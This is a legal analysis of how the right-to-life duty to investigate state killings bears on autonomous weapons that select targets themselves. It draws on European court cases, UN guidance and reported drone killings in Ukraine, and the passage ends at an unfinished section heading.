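# The duty to investigate killings as an argument for human control over lethal force

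## The duty to investigate killings by the state, and weapons that select their own targets

The right to life obliges a state to investigate effectively any deaths it may have caused unlawfully. Courts and UN bodies developed this duty in cases about police officers, soldiers and prisons. Some lawyers now apply it to weapons that select and attack people without a human choosing each target. They argue that because a state must explain a killing afterwards, it must make sure beforehand that an explanation will be available. This would require either that the weapon keep records from which an independent investigator can reconstruct the attack, or that an identifiable person make each decision to kill. Critics answer that the duty applies only once someone has died, so it cannot support a ban on a weapon.

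### The right to life and its two limbs

Most of the law comes from two treaties. One is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty to which most states belong. Its article 6 requires the law to protect every human being's right to life and forbids states to take a life "arbitrarily". The UN Human Rights Committee, a body of independent experts that monitors the treaty, interpreted the article in its 2018 *General comment No. 36*. Under that interpretation, a killing that national law permits can still be arbitrary if it was unjust, unpredictable, unnecessary or disproportionate. States may not suspend the right to life, even in wartime.

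The European Convention on Human Rights (1950) binds the member states of the Council of Europe. Article 2 allows state agents to use lethal force only where it is "absolutely necessary" for one of a few aims, such as defending someone from unlawful violence. Individuals can take complaints to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, and much of the detailed law on investigations comes from the court's judgments.

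Lawyers divide the right to life into two limbs. The substantive limb forbids a state to kill people arbitrarily, and the procedural limb requires it to investigate suspicious deaths. A state may breach only the procedural limb if its police shoot a man lawfully but its prosecutors never investigate, or only the substantive limb if its soldiers kill unlawfully but a coroner establishes exactly how.

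The duty to investigate is also a positive obligation, meaning a duty to act rather than to refrain. Other positive obligations under the right to life include passing laws that restrict the use of firearms, training the people who carry them and planning operations to keep the danger to life low. The UN Human Rights Committee asks states to take reasonable measures against threats from private persons, as long as these do not burden the state disproportionately, but it expects "all necessary measures" to prevent killings by a state's own law-enforcement officials. The argument about autonomous weapons would add a duty to choose means of force that leave evidence behind.

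### McCann and the origin of the duty

Neither article 6 nor article 2 mentions investigations. The European Court of Human Rights inferred the duty in 1995, in *McCann and Others v. The United Kingdom*. In March 1988 soldiers of the SAS, a British special forces regiment, had shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army (IRA) in Gibraltar. The soldiers' superiors had told them that a car bomb was in place and that any of the three could set it off by pressing a button. The three turned out to have no weapons or detonator, and there was no bomb in the car. Their relatives complained about the killings and about the inquest that followed, which they thought too weak to count as a proper inquiry.

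The Court's reasoning on investigation is confined to paragraph 161 of the judgment. The Court first observed that a ban on arbitrary killing by state agents "would be ineffective, in practice" if no procedure existed for reviewing whether a killing was lawful. It then read article 2 together with article 1, in which states undertake to "secure" the Convention's rights to everyone within their jurisdiction. Securing a right requires more than not violating it. The Court concluded that, by implication, the two articles require some form of effective official investigation when people die through the use of force by agents of the state, among others.

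The judges in *McCann* inferred the duty to investigate from what the ban on killing needs in order to work. Lawyers who argue from investigation to weapon design apply the same reasoning to an earlier stage, the choice of weapon. They argue that if the ban is ineffective without an investigation, and an investigation is ineffective without evidence, a state must not choose weapons that destroy the evidence or never produce it. *McCann* supports this kind of reasoning but does not show how far it can go, and the judges themselves did not take it far. They found it unnecessary to decide what form an investigation should take. They also left open whether article 2 implies a right for relatives to bring a civil action, since other articles of the Convention dealt with access to courts more directly.

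The relatives lost on the procedural limb. They had objected that there was no independent police investigation, that officers neglected normal scene-of-crime procedures and did not trace every eyewitness, and that the jury came from a garrison town with close ties to the military. But the inquest lasted nineteen days and heard seventy-nine witnesses, and the relatives' lawyers cross-examined soldiers and police officers who had planned and carried out the operation. The Court found this sufficient, even though government public-interest certificates had prevented the inquest from examining the soldiers' training in detail. An investigation can evidently satisfy article 2 with some of the facts missing, which counts against treating every loss of evidence as a breach.

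The United Kingdom lost on the substantive limb. The judges accepted that the four soldiers honestly believed they had to shoot, but found fault with the people who had organised the operation. The authorities had let the suspects into Gibraltar when they could have arrested them at the border, and had made too little allowance for the chance that their intelligence was wrong. One soldier had given the car a cursory look from outside, noticed that its aerial seemed out of place and reported a "suspect car bomb". The four soldiers testified that they were told it was definitely a bomb. The Court could trace that distortion because the people along the chain could be asked what they had reported and heard. Human rights judges thus already use the substantive limb to examine decisions made well before a shot is fired, without relying on the duty to investigate.

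### What an effective investigation is like

Later judgments and the Human Rights Committee filled in much of what *McCann* left open. Four qualities recur.

- **Independent.** The investigators must have no ties to the people whose conduct they are examining. A regiment that investigates its own soldiers does not meet this standard.
- **Prompt.** The inquiry must start quickly and keep moving, before witnesses forget and physical evidence disappears. Where appropriate, the authorities must open it on their own initiative, without waiting for a complaint.
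- **Thorough.** The investigators must gather what they need to establish how the person died and whether the killing was lawful, with an autopsy where one is relevant. They should also look at the responsibility of superiors, and not only of whoever fired.
- **Open to the family.** The next of kin should learn the relevant details, have legal standing in the investigation and be able to present evidence of their own. The authorities should publish their findings, with only those redactions that are absolutely necessary.

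Several of these failed at once in a case from Northern Ireland. Dermot McShane died in Londonderry in July 1996, during a major public disturbance, when an army vehicle drove over a piece of hoarding he was sheltering behind. Amnesty International UK's *McShane v the United Kingdom* reports that the European Court found the investigation had been neither independent nor expeditious, and that nobody could compel the vehicle's driver to testify at the inquest. The case shows that investigators may be unable to get an explanation even when a human being was in control and that person's identity is known.

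### Law enforcement and armed conflict

When the state may lawfully kill depends on whether it is enforcing the law or fighting an armed conflict. In law enforcement, officials may kill intentionally only when that is strictly necessary to protect life from an imminent threat. They may not shoot a fleeing convict who endangers nobody. In an armed conflict, international humanitarian law (the law of war) applies as well. Soldiers may attack enemy fighters who pose no immediate threat, such as a sleeping platoon, but they must distinguish fighters from civilians, take precautions before attacking, and refrain from attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians.

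The fact that soldiers carried out a killing does not determine which standard applies. The men who fired in Gibraltar were soldiers, and the British government told the Court that the IRA considered itself at war with the United Kingdom. The judges still judged the shootings by the caution they expected of "law enforcement personnel in a democratic society". The duty to investigate developed largely through cases of this kind, but most of the debate about autonomous weapons concerns battlefields, where lawyers disagree about how much of the duty still applies.

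### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

An autonomous weapon system is commonly defined as a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention, though states have not agreed on a definition. Humans design the weapon, define what counts as a target, and decide when and where to send it, but no human picks the particular person or object it strikes.

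A decision-support system is software that recommends or ranks targets for a human who formally decides. It might compare drone footage with intercepted calls and propose a list of buildings, and an officer then approves some and rejects others. An identifiable person therefore approves each target before it is attacked, but may have only seconds to think and little idea of how the software reached its result.

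Much military AI fits neither description. In the war in Ukraine, both armies widely use drones whose cameras lock on to a target in the last stretch of flight, after an operator has chosen it. Jamming often cuts the radio link near the target, and the software then continues the attack. Because a human selected the target, these drones are not autonomous weapons under the working definition.

### The reported killings in Ukraine

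Two reports from 2026 describe weapons in Ukraine that went further. New Scientist published one on 10 June, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). It described a test about two years earlier, which reportedly took place near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Ten Ukrainian quadcopters flew to the front line and switched to an AI setting called "Terminator mode", in which they were to find and attack anything in a given area. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers*.

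The evidence for the deaths is thin. No account describes anyone watching the attack. According to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026), a Ukrainian digest of the story, human pilots later flew other drones over the area and found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, so the Ukrainians concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them. The story depends on the account of Kokhanovskyy, who runs the drone company Aero Center and has an interest in the matter. Small Wars Journal notes that Ukraine's rules forbid fully autonomous targeting at the final stage and that Kokhanovskyy wants those rules changed. It also reports that the company is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors that need a human only at the last step. A Ukrainian commander said that pilots in his unit use only semi-autonomous systems,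 in which people make the key decisions.

The other report is better supported. On 24 August 2026, The New York Times reported that a Russian drone controlled by an experimental AI system had killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July. *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026) names them as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksiy Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpiy, 48. According to Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026), experts believe these are the first deaths Russia has inflicted with no human in the loop.

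Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a detailed summary of the newspaper's article, sets out the grounds for calling the drone autonomous. Ukrainian drone experts, officials and forensic investigators examined its wreckage and that of other Molniya drones, a cheap Russian model, that had struck the city. The drones had cameras but no antennas through which an operator could have controlled them. The drone that killed flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Inside the drones, investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars. The one in the Zaporizhzhia drone was not encrypted, so the experts could examine the terrain images it used to stay on course and code that, they said, showed what kinds of target it had been trained to recognise.

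These findings come from one side in the war. The Ukrainians showed the newspaper's reporters the wreckage of two such drones, and the reporters photographed the Nvidia module in each, but the article has no picture of the drone that killed the three civilians. Still, the missing antennas and the radio silence make it hard to believe that anyone was steering by radio.

An operator is thought to have programmed the drone to fly to the gas station, and the drone is thought to have selected the propane tanks there on its own. It hit a wall short of the tanks and exploded. On this account, the drone selected an object, and the people died because it missed. A piloted drone could have crashed in the same way. The lawyer León Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the deaths, and observes that the operators had chosen "a target category, not a victim" (Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is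 Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*). If the 2024 test happened as Kokhanovskyy described it, it is the clearer case of machines selecting human beings as targets.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz also contends that when drones fly without a link behind enemy lines, nobody can verify what they saw or targeted, even after the strike. The Zaporizhzhia case supports this only in part. From the wreckage, the experts recovered the map images and target categories that were on board at launch, but the published findings include no record of what the camera saw in the last seconds or how the software interpreted it. The experts could read the computer only because it had come down on Ukrainian territory and the Russians had left it unencrypted.

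Weapons of this kind were still largely experimental in late 2026. Ukraine says that Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, and its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said that Ukrainian forces are testing systems in Crimea that select their own targets, Meduza reports. No deaths from the Crimean tests were publicly known by August. In *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Bondar (2026) infers from battlefield behaviour that another Russian drone, the V2U, selects targets independently and follows visual markings to coordinate with others in its group. Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Ukraine's president, says in Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026) that Russian forces used V2U drones against gas stations in Kharkiv in May. He expects Russia's long-range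 Shahed drones to eventually identify targets with neural networks, because jamming will make satellite navigation useless over both countries.

No treaty deals specifically with such weapons. Governments met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate one, and agreed to keep talking without firmly committing to rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). For now, anyone seeking to hold a state to account for a death like those in Zaporizhzhia must rely on law that predates the technology, including the duty to investigate.

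## What an investigator must be able to find out

Whether a weapon leaves a killing unexplained depends on what an investigation must be able to find out. In *Armani Da Silva v. the United Kingdom* (2016), the European Court of Human Rights held that an adequate investigation must be capable of establishing the facts, determining whether the force was justified, and identifying and, if appropriate, punishing those responsible. The case concerned Jean Charles de Menezes, whom police officers shot dead at Stockwell Underground station in London in July 2005 after mistaking him for a suicide bomber. No officer stood trial, and his cousin took the case to the court.

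A more detailed list appears in OHCHR's *The Minnesota Protocol on the Investigation of Potentially Unlawful Death (2016)* (2017), the UN human rights office's manual for such inquiries. Heyns (2016), who started the manual's revision as the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, described the revised version in *Extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* as essentially a restatement of existing standards. The manual is not a treaty, but the UN Human Rights Committee wants investigations to follow it.

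Under the manual, investigators must at least take all reasonable steps to identify the victim, preserve the evidence, find witnesses, and determine the cause, place, time and manner of death (natural, accident, suicide or homicide). They must also work out who was involved and what each person was responsible for, up through the chain of command. They should look for reasonable measures that might have prevented the death and policies that contributed to it. The UN Human Rights Committee adds that states should establish why their forces targeted a particular person, on what legal basis, and what procedures they followed before, during and after the killing.

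### The five questions

These demands come down to five questions about any killing.

1. What physically happened?
2. Who or what chose the target?
3. On what information, and for what reason?
4. Under which rule, and with whose authorisation?
5. Who set the limits on the use of force, and who could have stopped the attack?

Neither UN text organizes its requirements this way, and this report added the words "or what" to the second question to cover weapons that select their own targets. The manual refers to "direct perpetrators" on the assumption that they are people.

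A use of force is investigable if an investigator can later answer these questions well enough to decide whether the killing was lawful and who was responsible. The investigator must be independent and have ordinary legal powers, which according to OHCHR include compelling witnesses and demanding evidence.

On this definition, investigability is a property of a particular use of force, not of a type of weapon. A soldier who fires a rifle alone at night leaves much less evidence than one who fires the same rifle in front of colleagues and a camera. Investigability also depends on what investigators could find, whether or not anyone looks. The driver in the McShane case could have explained what he did, even though nobody could compel him to. If investigators can establish that nobody was in a position to stop an attack, they have answered the last question, even though the answer may well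 be grounds for condemning the people who planned it.

How fully a killing can be investigated also varies. The duty to investigate is an obligation of means, so the authorities must take reasonable steps to secure evidence but need not succeed every time. After the Stockwell shooting, the Independent Police Complaints Commission (IPCC), the body that then investigated the police in England and Wales, kept more than 800 exhibits and took nearly 890 witness statements. Even so, hard drives were missing from the train, there were concerns about the station's CCTV tapes, and someone may have altered a surveillance log. The European Court of Human Rights concluded that none of these problems proved central. Missing or unreliable evidence seriously damages an investigation only when investigators cannot establish the same facts from another source. They have many other sources after a shooting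 in a crowded Underground station, but may have none after a strike by a drone flying alone behind enemy lines.

What the shooter knew and why they fired often decide whether a killing was lawful. Under the test the Strasbourg judges have applied since *McCann*, a mistaken killing can be justified if the shooter honestly believed, for what seemed good reasons at the time, that force was necessary. The judges try to put themselves in the shooter's position, and they use the reasonableness of the belief mainly as evidence of whether the shooter really held it. By their own account, they had found violations in self-defence cases only where they did not accept that the belief was honest or where the force was wholly disproportionate.

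The physical evidence from Stockwell, where an unarmed man was shot dead on a train, could not show whether the killing was an honest mistake or murder. To tell which it was, the IPCC looked at what the two officers who fired had been told: their briefing, the surveillance teams' identification of de Menezes, an order to "stop" him, and the events of the previous two weeks.

A machine has no beliefs, so if software selects a target, there may be nobody who believed anything about that person at the moment of firing, and a court could not apply the usual test of honest belief. It would probably have to ask the people who installed and configured the system what they knew about its errors and why they accepted them. The judges in *McCann* examined the planners of that operation in much the same way.

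### A man with a phone

Suppose a man walks towards a border fence at night with a phone in his hand, and a bullet from the border post kills him. The border force may shoot to kill only to protect life from an imminent threat. The man threatened nobody, so the killing was at best a mistake, and an investigator has to find out what kind.

In version A, an officer watches the man through binoculars and shoots him. Investigators have the body, the bullet, the rifle and the officer. They can ask her what she saw and what her superiors had told her, and compare her account with her colleagues' accounts. But if nobody else was looking, they depend on her word for what she was thinking, and she has reasons not to be fully truthful.

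In version B, a gun with a camera and image-recognition software fires on its own and keeps full records. Investigators can see the frames the software analysed and that it scored the phone as a handgun with 91% confidence. They can also see that the threshold for firing was 85%, and that a named commander had lowered it from 95% a month before. They can find out who was on duty and whether that person could have switched the gun off. The records do not show why the software classified the phone as a handgun. Investigators could look for the cause by rerunning the software on the same images with small changes, such as a different angle or less light.

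Version C has the same gun without the records. The autopsy gives the cause of death, and staff can confirm that the gun was in automatic mode. Purchase papers and standing orders show who approved the installation. The images and the score no longer exist, and nobody can prove which threshold was in use that night. The investigators cannot tell whether the software misclassified the phone as a weapon, reacted to something behind the man or fired because of a fault.

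In version D, the software marks the man as armed and an officer presses "approve" after four seconds. The system logs the alert, the officer's name and the times of the alert and approval, but saves no images. The officer can say that he saw a red box labelled "handgun" and trusted it. This is an honest and complete account of his reasons, but it doesn't explain why the software applied that label.

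| Can investigators establish... | A: officer fired | B: system fired, full records | C: system fired, no records | D: officer approved after four seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What physically happened? | Yes | Yes | Little beyond the cause of death | Mostly |
| Who or what chose the target? | Yes, the officer | Yes, the software | Probably the software | Formally the officer, in practice perhaps the software |
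| On what information, and for what reason? | Only through the officer's account | The information, and part of the reason | No | The officer's reason, but not the software's |
| Under which rule and authorisation? | Yes | Yes | Only in general terms | Yes |
| Who set the limits and could have stopped it? | Yes | Yes | Only in part | The limits, but perhaps not whether the officer had a real chance to refuse |

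How much investigators can check does not depend only on whether a human or a machine did the killing. They can check more in version B than in version A, where the most important evidence is one person's memory. This assumes that the records are complete and genuine, which is much harder to achieve in a weapon than to stipulate in an example. Version C is the worst because the information on which the software acted is lost.

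Version D is the most likely to mislead an investigator. It produces a name, a time and a signature, which inquiries usually have trouble getting, so a hurried investigator might stop there. Yet if four seconds were too few to judge the image, the approval was nominal, and the software made the real selection and left almost as little record as in version C. A state could greatly improve version D by saving the images, which would help investigators reconstruct the killing, without giving the officer any more time. Giving him a full minute might have prevented the killing, but a state could do that and still save nothing.

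### Lost facts and withheld facts

Investigators may be unable to answer a question because nobody has the information or because somebody is withholding it. In version C, the camera's images are gone, so no court can order anyone to produce them. In version B, the images exist, but the border force might refuse to hand them over. State secrecy and manufacturers' trade secrets keep existing information from investigators, whereas even the makers of an opaque machine-learning model may not know why it produced an output.

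When facts are withheld, investigators can use their legal powers to demand evidence. OHCHR maintains that families and the public have a right to information in state records about serious violations, even when a military or security agency holds those records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), which covers software agents in general, suggests that companies could keep activity logs and internal documentation, including some sensitive material, and give them to investigators on request. If a state still refuses to disclose evidence that only it could produce, a tribunal may be able to draw an adverse inference, meaning that it counts the refusal against the state.

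An adverse inference can sometimes help when facts have been lost too, because a judge may blame the state for losing them. The inference decides the case, but the relatives still do not learn why the man died. The risk of losing facts is greater with software that acts on short-lived inputs. According to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which deals with security incidents involving AI agents, the manipulated material that misleads an agent may exist only before or during its run. Such material has to be saved at the time.

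Investigators often cannot tell whether a record was never made or is being withheld. A border force that says its camera was not recording, for example, may be telling the truth or protecting itself.

Withheld facts can surface after many years, but some may be lost by then because witnesses die and papers disappear. From 1961 East Germany laid mines and installed automatic-firing devices along its border with West Germany, and its authorities kept the resulting deaths secret. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany* (2001) describes how German courts tried former leaders after reunification. By then the judges could quote orders that had been secret, including a 1967 instruction to lay mines to bring about the "arrest or annihilation" of people crossing. But the number of dead remained uncertain. Prosecutors counted 264, while a group called the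 13 August Working Party counted 938.

### What investigability is not

Debates about military AI use several neighbouring terms, and a system can satisfy one of them without making a killing investigable.

A model is explainable if a person can get a readable account of why it produced an output. If the border gun showed the duty officer the words "dark metal object, held at chest height" and deleted them a minute later, its model would be explainable, but investigators arriving in the morning would learn nothing from the explanation. Version B's software does not explain its outputs, but its records show what its sensors detected, how it classified the phone, and who set the confidence level required for firing. For most purposes, a court would need little more.

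Traceability is the ability to link an outcome to the components and people behind it. Ukrainian experts could identify the Zaporizhzhia drone's Russian model and components, but their published findings do not show what was in its camera's view before it struck. Investigators need traceability to find out who was involved, but a list of parts and signatures does not show why an attack happened.

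If a weapon is very simple, knowing beforehand how it will behave can almost take the place of records. Klaus Seifert was 18 when he stepped on an East German landmine in April 1971, and he later died of his injuries in the West. The mine would have exploded under anyone, so nobody needed a log to know why it did. Tests of image-recognition software might show that it mistakes one phone in a thousand for a handgun, and commanders could then forecast its errors quite accurately. But without records, investigators of a particular death could not tell whether it resulted from one of the expected errors, a mechanical fault or a shot that an operator fired by hand. Good records may also make it easy to reconstruct a failure that nobody foresaw, such as one caused by a lamp reflected in the phone's screen.

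A killing can be investigated without every detail being made public. The European Court of Human Rights does not automatically require police files to be published, since publication can harm private individuals or other investigations. The de Menezes family received regular briefings and a fifty-page note on the prosecutors' reasoning, and their lawyers questioned witnesses at the inquest. OHCHR also accepts limits on openness to protect privacy or intelligence sources, but never where they would conceal a victim's fate or leave those responsible unpunished. Publicity alone does not make a killing possible to investigate. Newspapers in several countries reported the "Terminator mode" attack near Chasiv Yar, but no account includes an eyewitness.

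Criminal responsibility is easy to confuse with investigability, because people often ask for an investigation in the hope of a conviction. The Stockwell inquiry identified the men who fired and reconstructed what they had believed. Prosecutors then decided that they had too little evidence to convict any individual, and instead prosecuted the police force as an organisation for a safety offence. The Strasbourg judges accepted this outcome. The Council of Europe's *Grand Chamber judgment Armani Da Silva v the United Kingdom* (2016) summarises their finding that the authorities had not failed in their duty to conduct an investigation capable of identifying and, if appropriate, punishing those responsible. The words "if appropriate" matter because the Court's older judgments referred only to identification and punishment.

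A person can also be guilty of a killing that nobody can investigate. A guard who shoots a man unseen and destroys the body has committed murder, even if no one can ever prove it. People can also be guilty without having chosen a victim. German judges convicted Fritz Streletz and Heinz Kessler of intentional homicide for several border deaths, most of them caused by mines. Both men had sat on the council whose decisions made the border orders possible, and they knew that people were dying as a result. Commanders of autonomous weapons can therefore still be criminally liable when software picks the target. But prosecutors must prove what the commanders knew and ordered, and in version C they could do so only from papers and testimony.

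When investigation is kept separate from punishment, an unlawful killing may go unpunished. Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission, which intervened in the Stockwell case, counted 55 deaths from police shootings in England and Wales between 1990 and 2014 and no convictions of armed officers, even where an inquest jury had found an unlawful killing. The British government replied that when a whole system fails, blaming the last person in the chain can be unfair and also dangerous, because the faults in the system then go uncorrected. Both points apply to version D. The officer who pressed "approve" is the easiest person to name and perhaps the easiest to punish, but the decision that mattered may have been the commander's choice to give him only a label to go on and four seconds to decide.

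## The argument from investigation after a killing to design before it

Investigators can use only the evidence that a weapon and its users leave behind, and a state determines much of that evidence when it chooses the weapon. The argument that the duty to investigate should govern this choice has four premises.

1. A state must effectively investigate deaths that its forces may have caused unlawfully.
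2. An investigation can be effective only if investigators can recover certain facts about the decision to kill.
3. A state may not choose a means of killing that makes those facts unrecoverable.
4. Only an auditable system or an individual human decision keeps them recoverable.

A weapon is auditable if its records let an independent investigator reconstruct a particular use of force. If the argument's premises are true, a state may let a weapon select and attack people only if the weapon is auditable. Otherwise, each use of lethal force requires an individual human decision, meaning that an identifiable person decides to use it against a particular target at a particular time.

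### What the premises depend on

Courts have firmly established the duty to investigate for killings by police officers and for operations like the one in Gibraltar. The duty can limit military weapons only if it also holds in war and abroad, where lawyers disagree about its reach. Even where it applies, the duty covers only suspicious deaths, and many killings in war are plainly lawful. But commanders cannot know beforehand which attacks will later look suspicious, so a state that wants to be able to investigate any attack has to preserve evidence from all of them.

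The second premise is false if it means that investigators must be able to establish every fact. The European Court of Human Rights accepted the Gibraltar inquest and the Stockwell inquiry, though both had gaps. The premise is more plausible for facts that decide whether a killing was lawful and that investigators cannot get from another source. When software selects the target, the most important of these facts is usually the information the software acted on.

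It is harder to settle how detailed the explanation must be. Much image-recognition software runs on neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. If investigators must learn why such a network labelled a phone as a handgun, many systems might not meet the requirement. If investigators need only the image, the label, the confidence score and the threshold for firing, engineers can build a system that records them.

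The third premise extends the reasoning in *McCann* by applying the duty to a state's choice of weapon, not only to what the state does after a death. This extension works only if the duty governs a state's choice of means at all. The closest precedents are cases in which courts required forces to be identifiable in advance. The duty must also be strict enough to rule a weapon out. Critics deny that it is, because a state only has to take reasonable steps to investigate. A milder version of the premise avoids that objection by requiring a state to take reasonable steps to keep the facts recoverable, whatever weapon it uses.

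The fourth premise is an empirical claim about machines and people, so no court could settle it by reading a treaty. It does not require either option to preserve the facts every time, and a human decision fails to do so in the case of the four-second approval at the border post. But the word "only" is essential, because if some other arrangement preserved the facts equally well, a state could choose that instead and the conclusion would not follow.

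### Three possible rules

The mildest rule one could draw from these premises is a records rule, under which weapons that select and attack people must keep records of what they did. This rule needs only the milder version of the third premise. A state that fitted sturdy recorders would have complied even if it lost one in an explosion.

An audit-or-human rule is stricter. It requires a person to decide on each killing unless investigators could reconstruct each of the weapon's attacks from its records. It relies on the strict form of the third premise, and it makes some weapons unlawful to use. For example, a drone may record everything on a chip, but investigators will never read those records if the drone then blows itself up behind enemy lines. The state would have to transmit the data before impact, put a person in charge of each attack, or not use the drone.

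The strongest rule is a deployment ban, which would forbid states to use any weapon that kills without an individual human decision. The four premises do not justify a ban, because the fourth allows an auditable machine. Supporters of a ban must either show that no autonomous weapon can be auditable or give an argument that is not about evidence.

The rules have different results for the guns at the imaginary border post.

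| Rule | Gun fires on its own, full records | Gun fires on its own, no records | Officer approves after four seconds, no images saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records rule | Lawful | Unlawful until the state fits recorders | Unaffected, unless the rule also covers software that only recommends targets |
| Audit-or-human rule | Lawful | Unlawful | Lawful, if nominal approval counts as a decision |
| Deployment ban | Unlawful | Unlawful | Lawful, if nominal approval counts as a decision |

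The ban rules out the gun whose killings investigators could reconstruct best, but it may permit the four-second approval, from which they would learn much less. If investigation were all that mattered, the ban should permit the gun and rule out the approval.

### Who relies on investigation, and how much

*Positive Human Rights Obligation of States* (Akkuş, 2022), an article about policing, comes closest to the full argument. It treats investigation as one of several duties that police forces would have to meet if they used autonomous weapons. Akkuş argues that the state breaches the procedural limb of the right to life if humans cannot work out why a weapon acted as it did. The weapon's behaviour must therefore be "legible", and the state must be able to attribute responsibility if the force was illegal. Akkuş concludes that where a state meets both conditions, the duty to investigate may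 not require a human to be present when the weapon is used.

This argument rests on the duty to investigate, and it concludes that decisions to kill must be explainable, not that humans must control them. Akkuş then applies the same requirement to the substantive limb of the right to life, the ban on arbitrary killing. Suppose an autonomous weapon shot someone it had wrongly identified as a suicide bomber, as officers did at Stockwell, and a judge or prosecutor could not find out from its self-learning software why it fired. Akkuş would read the ban as requiring that each decision to use lethal force be understandable and explainable.

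Akkuş also considers whether European data protection law bans autonomous weapons, since it gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. That right has exceptions, including one for decisions that the law authorises with suitable safeguards, so Akkuş does not think it prohibits these weapons.

Akkuş cites judgments in which the European Court of Human Rights faulted Russia for dropping heavy bombs on the Chechen village of Katyr-Yurt, and for using flamethrowers, grenade launchers and tank cannon at a school full of hostages. These judgments confirm that the right to life restricts which weapons a state may choose. But the judges based their objection on the danger to civilians and hostages, not on any loss of evidence.

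Akkuş writes in the abstract that autonomous weapons cannot comply with the positive obligations under the right to life, but writes in the conclusion that existing case law does not show this. The article's reasoning fits the conclusion better than the abstract.

Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on unlawful killings, made an argument about responsibility that resembles Akkuş's argument about explanation. *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Heyns, 2013) lists the people who might answer for a robot's killing: programmers, those who build or sell the hardware, commanders, the subordinates who deploy the weapon, and political leaders. Heyns feared that none of them would be suitable. If a weapon's nature makes responsibility impossible, he wrote, states should regard its use as "unethical and unlawful as an abhorrent weapon". This claim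 has the same form as the third premise, with responsibility in place of facts.

Heyns did not think such a vacuum was inevitable. He suggested that states might assign responsibility in advance, or fit recording devices and review the footage after every killing. At that stage he asked for national moratoria, not a permanent ban. But he also objected that it might be inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, a problem that recording devices could not solve. He called this an "overriding consideration", because if the objection is sound, it applies however well the machines perform.

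*Human rights and the use of autonomous weapons systems* (Heyns, 2016) turned to policing. It built on a talk Heyns gave to government experts in Geneva in May 2014, which is reprinted in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a collection of the rapporteurs' work on these weapons. In the talk, he argued that if there is reason to think a death was unlawful and nobody is accountable for it, the lack of accountability itself violates the right to life. He ended by doubting that autonomous weapons could be lawful under human rights law without "some form of meaningful human control over every release of force". Meaningful human control is a contested standard that requires people to have enough understanding, time and power to govern a weapon's use of force.

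Much of the reasoning between those two points in the talk concerns dignity and arbitrariness. Heyns argued that a person must decide, in each case and in real time, whether there is no alternative to force, and must take responsibility for the outcome. He gave the example of a hostage siege in which a computer fires the police snipers' rifles together once every sniper has a clear shot. He thought this left enough human control because a person had chosen each target. Investigators would also have little trouble investigating such a killing, since they could ask each sniper about his choice.

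By 2017, Heyns had joined the two lines of thought in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*. He argued that the right to life requires accountability and that accountability depends on control, so without meaningful control it is hard to see how anyone could be responsible. He also held that full autonomy should remain unlawful even if the machines chose targets better than people and saved many lives. Accountability supports his case for human control, but his case for a ban does not depend on it.

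The duty to investigate has a smaller part in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. It appears under the right to a remedy, the last of six human rights obligations and principles they examine. They cite the UN Human Rights Committee's view that a failure to investigate and, where appropriate, prosecute can be a separate breach of the Covenant.

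Human Rights Watch then turns to punishment. Commanders are criminally responsible for their subordinates' crimes only if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. An operator often could not foresee what an autonomous weapon would do, and nobody can punish a machine. Victims would also struggle to sue manufacturers, partly because American law protects military contractors from many claims. The organisation calls the result an "accountability gap".

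Human Rights Watch maintains that nobody can currently examine and document how deep-learning systems, which use large neural networks, reach their decisions. If this made every useful reconstruction impossible, the audit-or-human rule would in effect ban autonomous weapons that rely on such systems. But the organisation uses the claim mainly to argue that operators could not predict or prevent errors. An unpredictable weapon can still leave investigators records of what it detected and which settings it used.

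Human Rights Watch and the clinic want a treaty prohibiting weapons that inherently operate without meaningful human control and all autonomous weapons that target people. They base the second prohibition on dignity and discrimination, because such weapons identify people by data such as weight, heat or sound. They think the dignity objection would remain even if the weapons never made a mistake, and perfect records would not remove it either.

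In *Defending the Boundary*, a briefing for the Geneva Academy (a centre for humanitarian and human rights law), Brehm (2017) argues that humans must stay involved in algorithmic targeting in a way that lets them explain the reasoning behind particular decisions. Brehm would also require them to be personally engaged in every use of force outside the conduct of hostilities. In hostilities, Brehm wants active human control over each attack, with limits on its area and duration so that people can notice changes and adjust.

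Brehm presents these requirements as ways to safeguard human dignity and human rights. She finds very little room for autonomous weapons in human rights law, because it imposes procedural requirements and requires states to "individuate" force rather than treat people merely as members of a category. An investigator's need for answers would support her demand for explanations but would not by itself support her demand for personal engagement, since the investigator could get those answers from good records even if no human took part in the shot.

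### Are there other ways to keep the facts?

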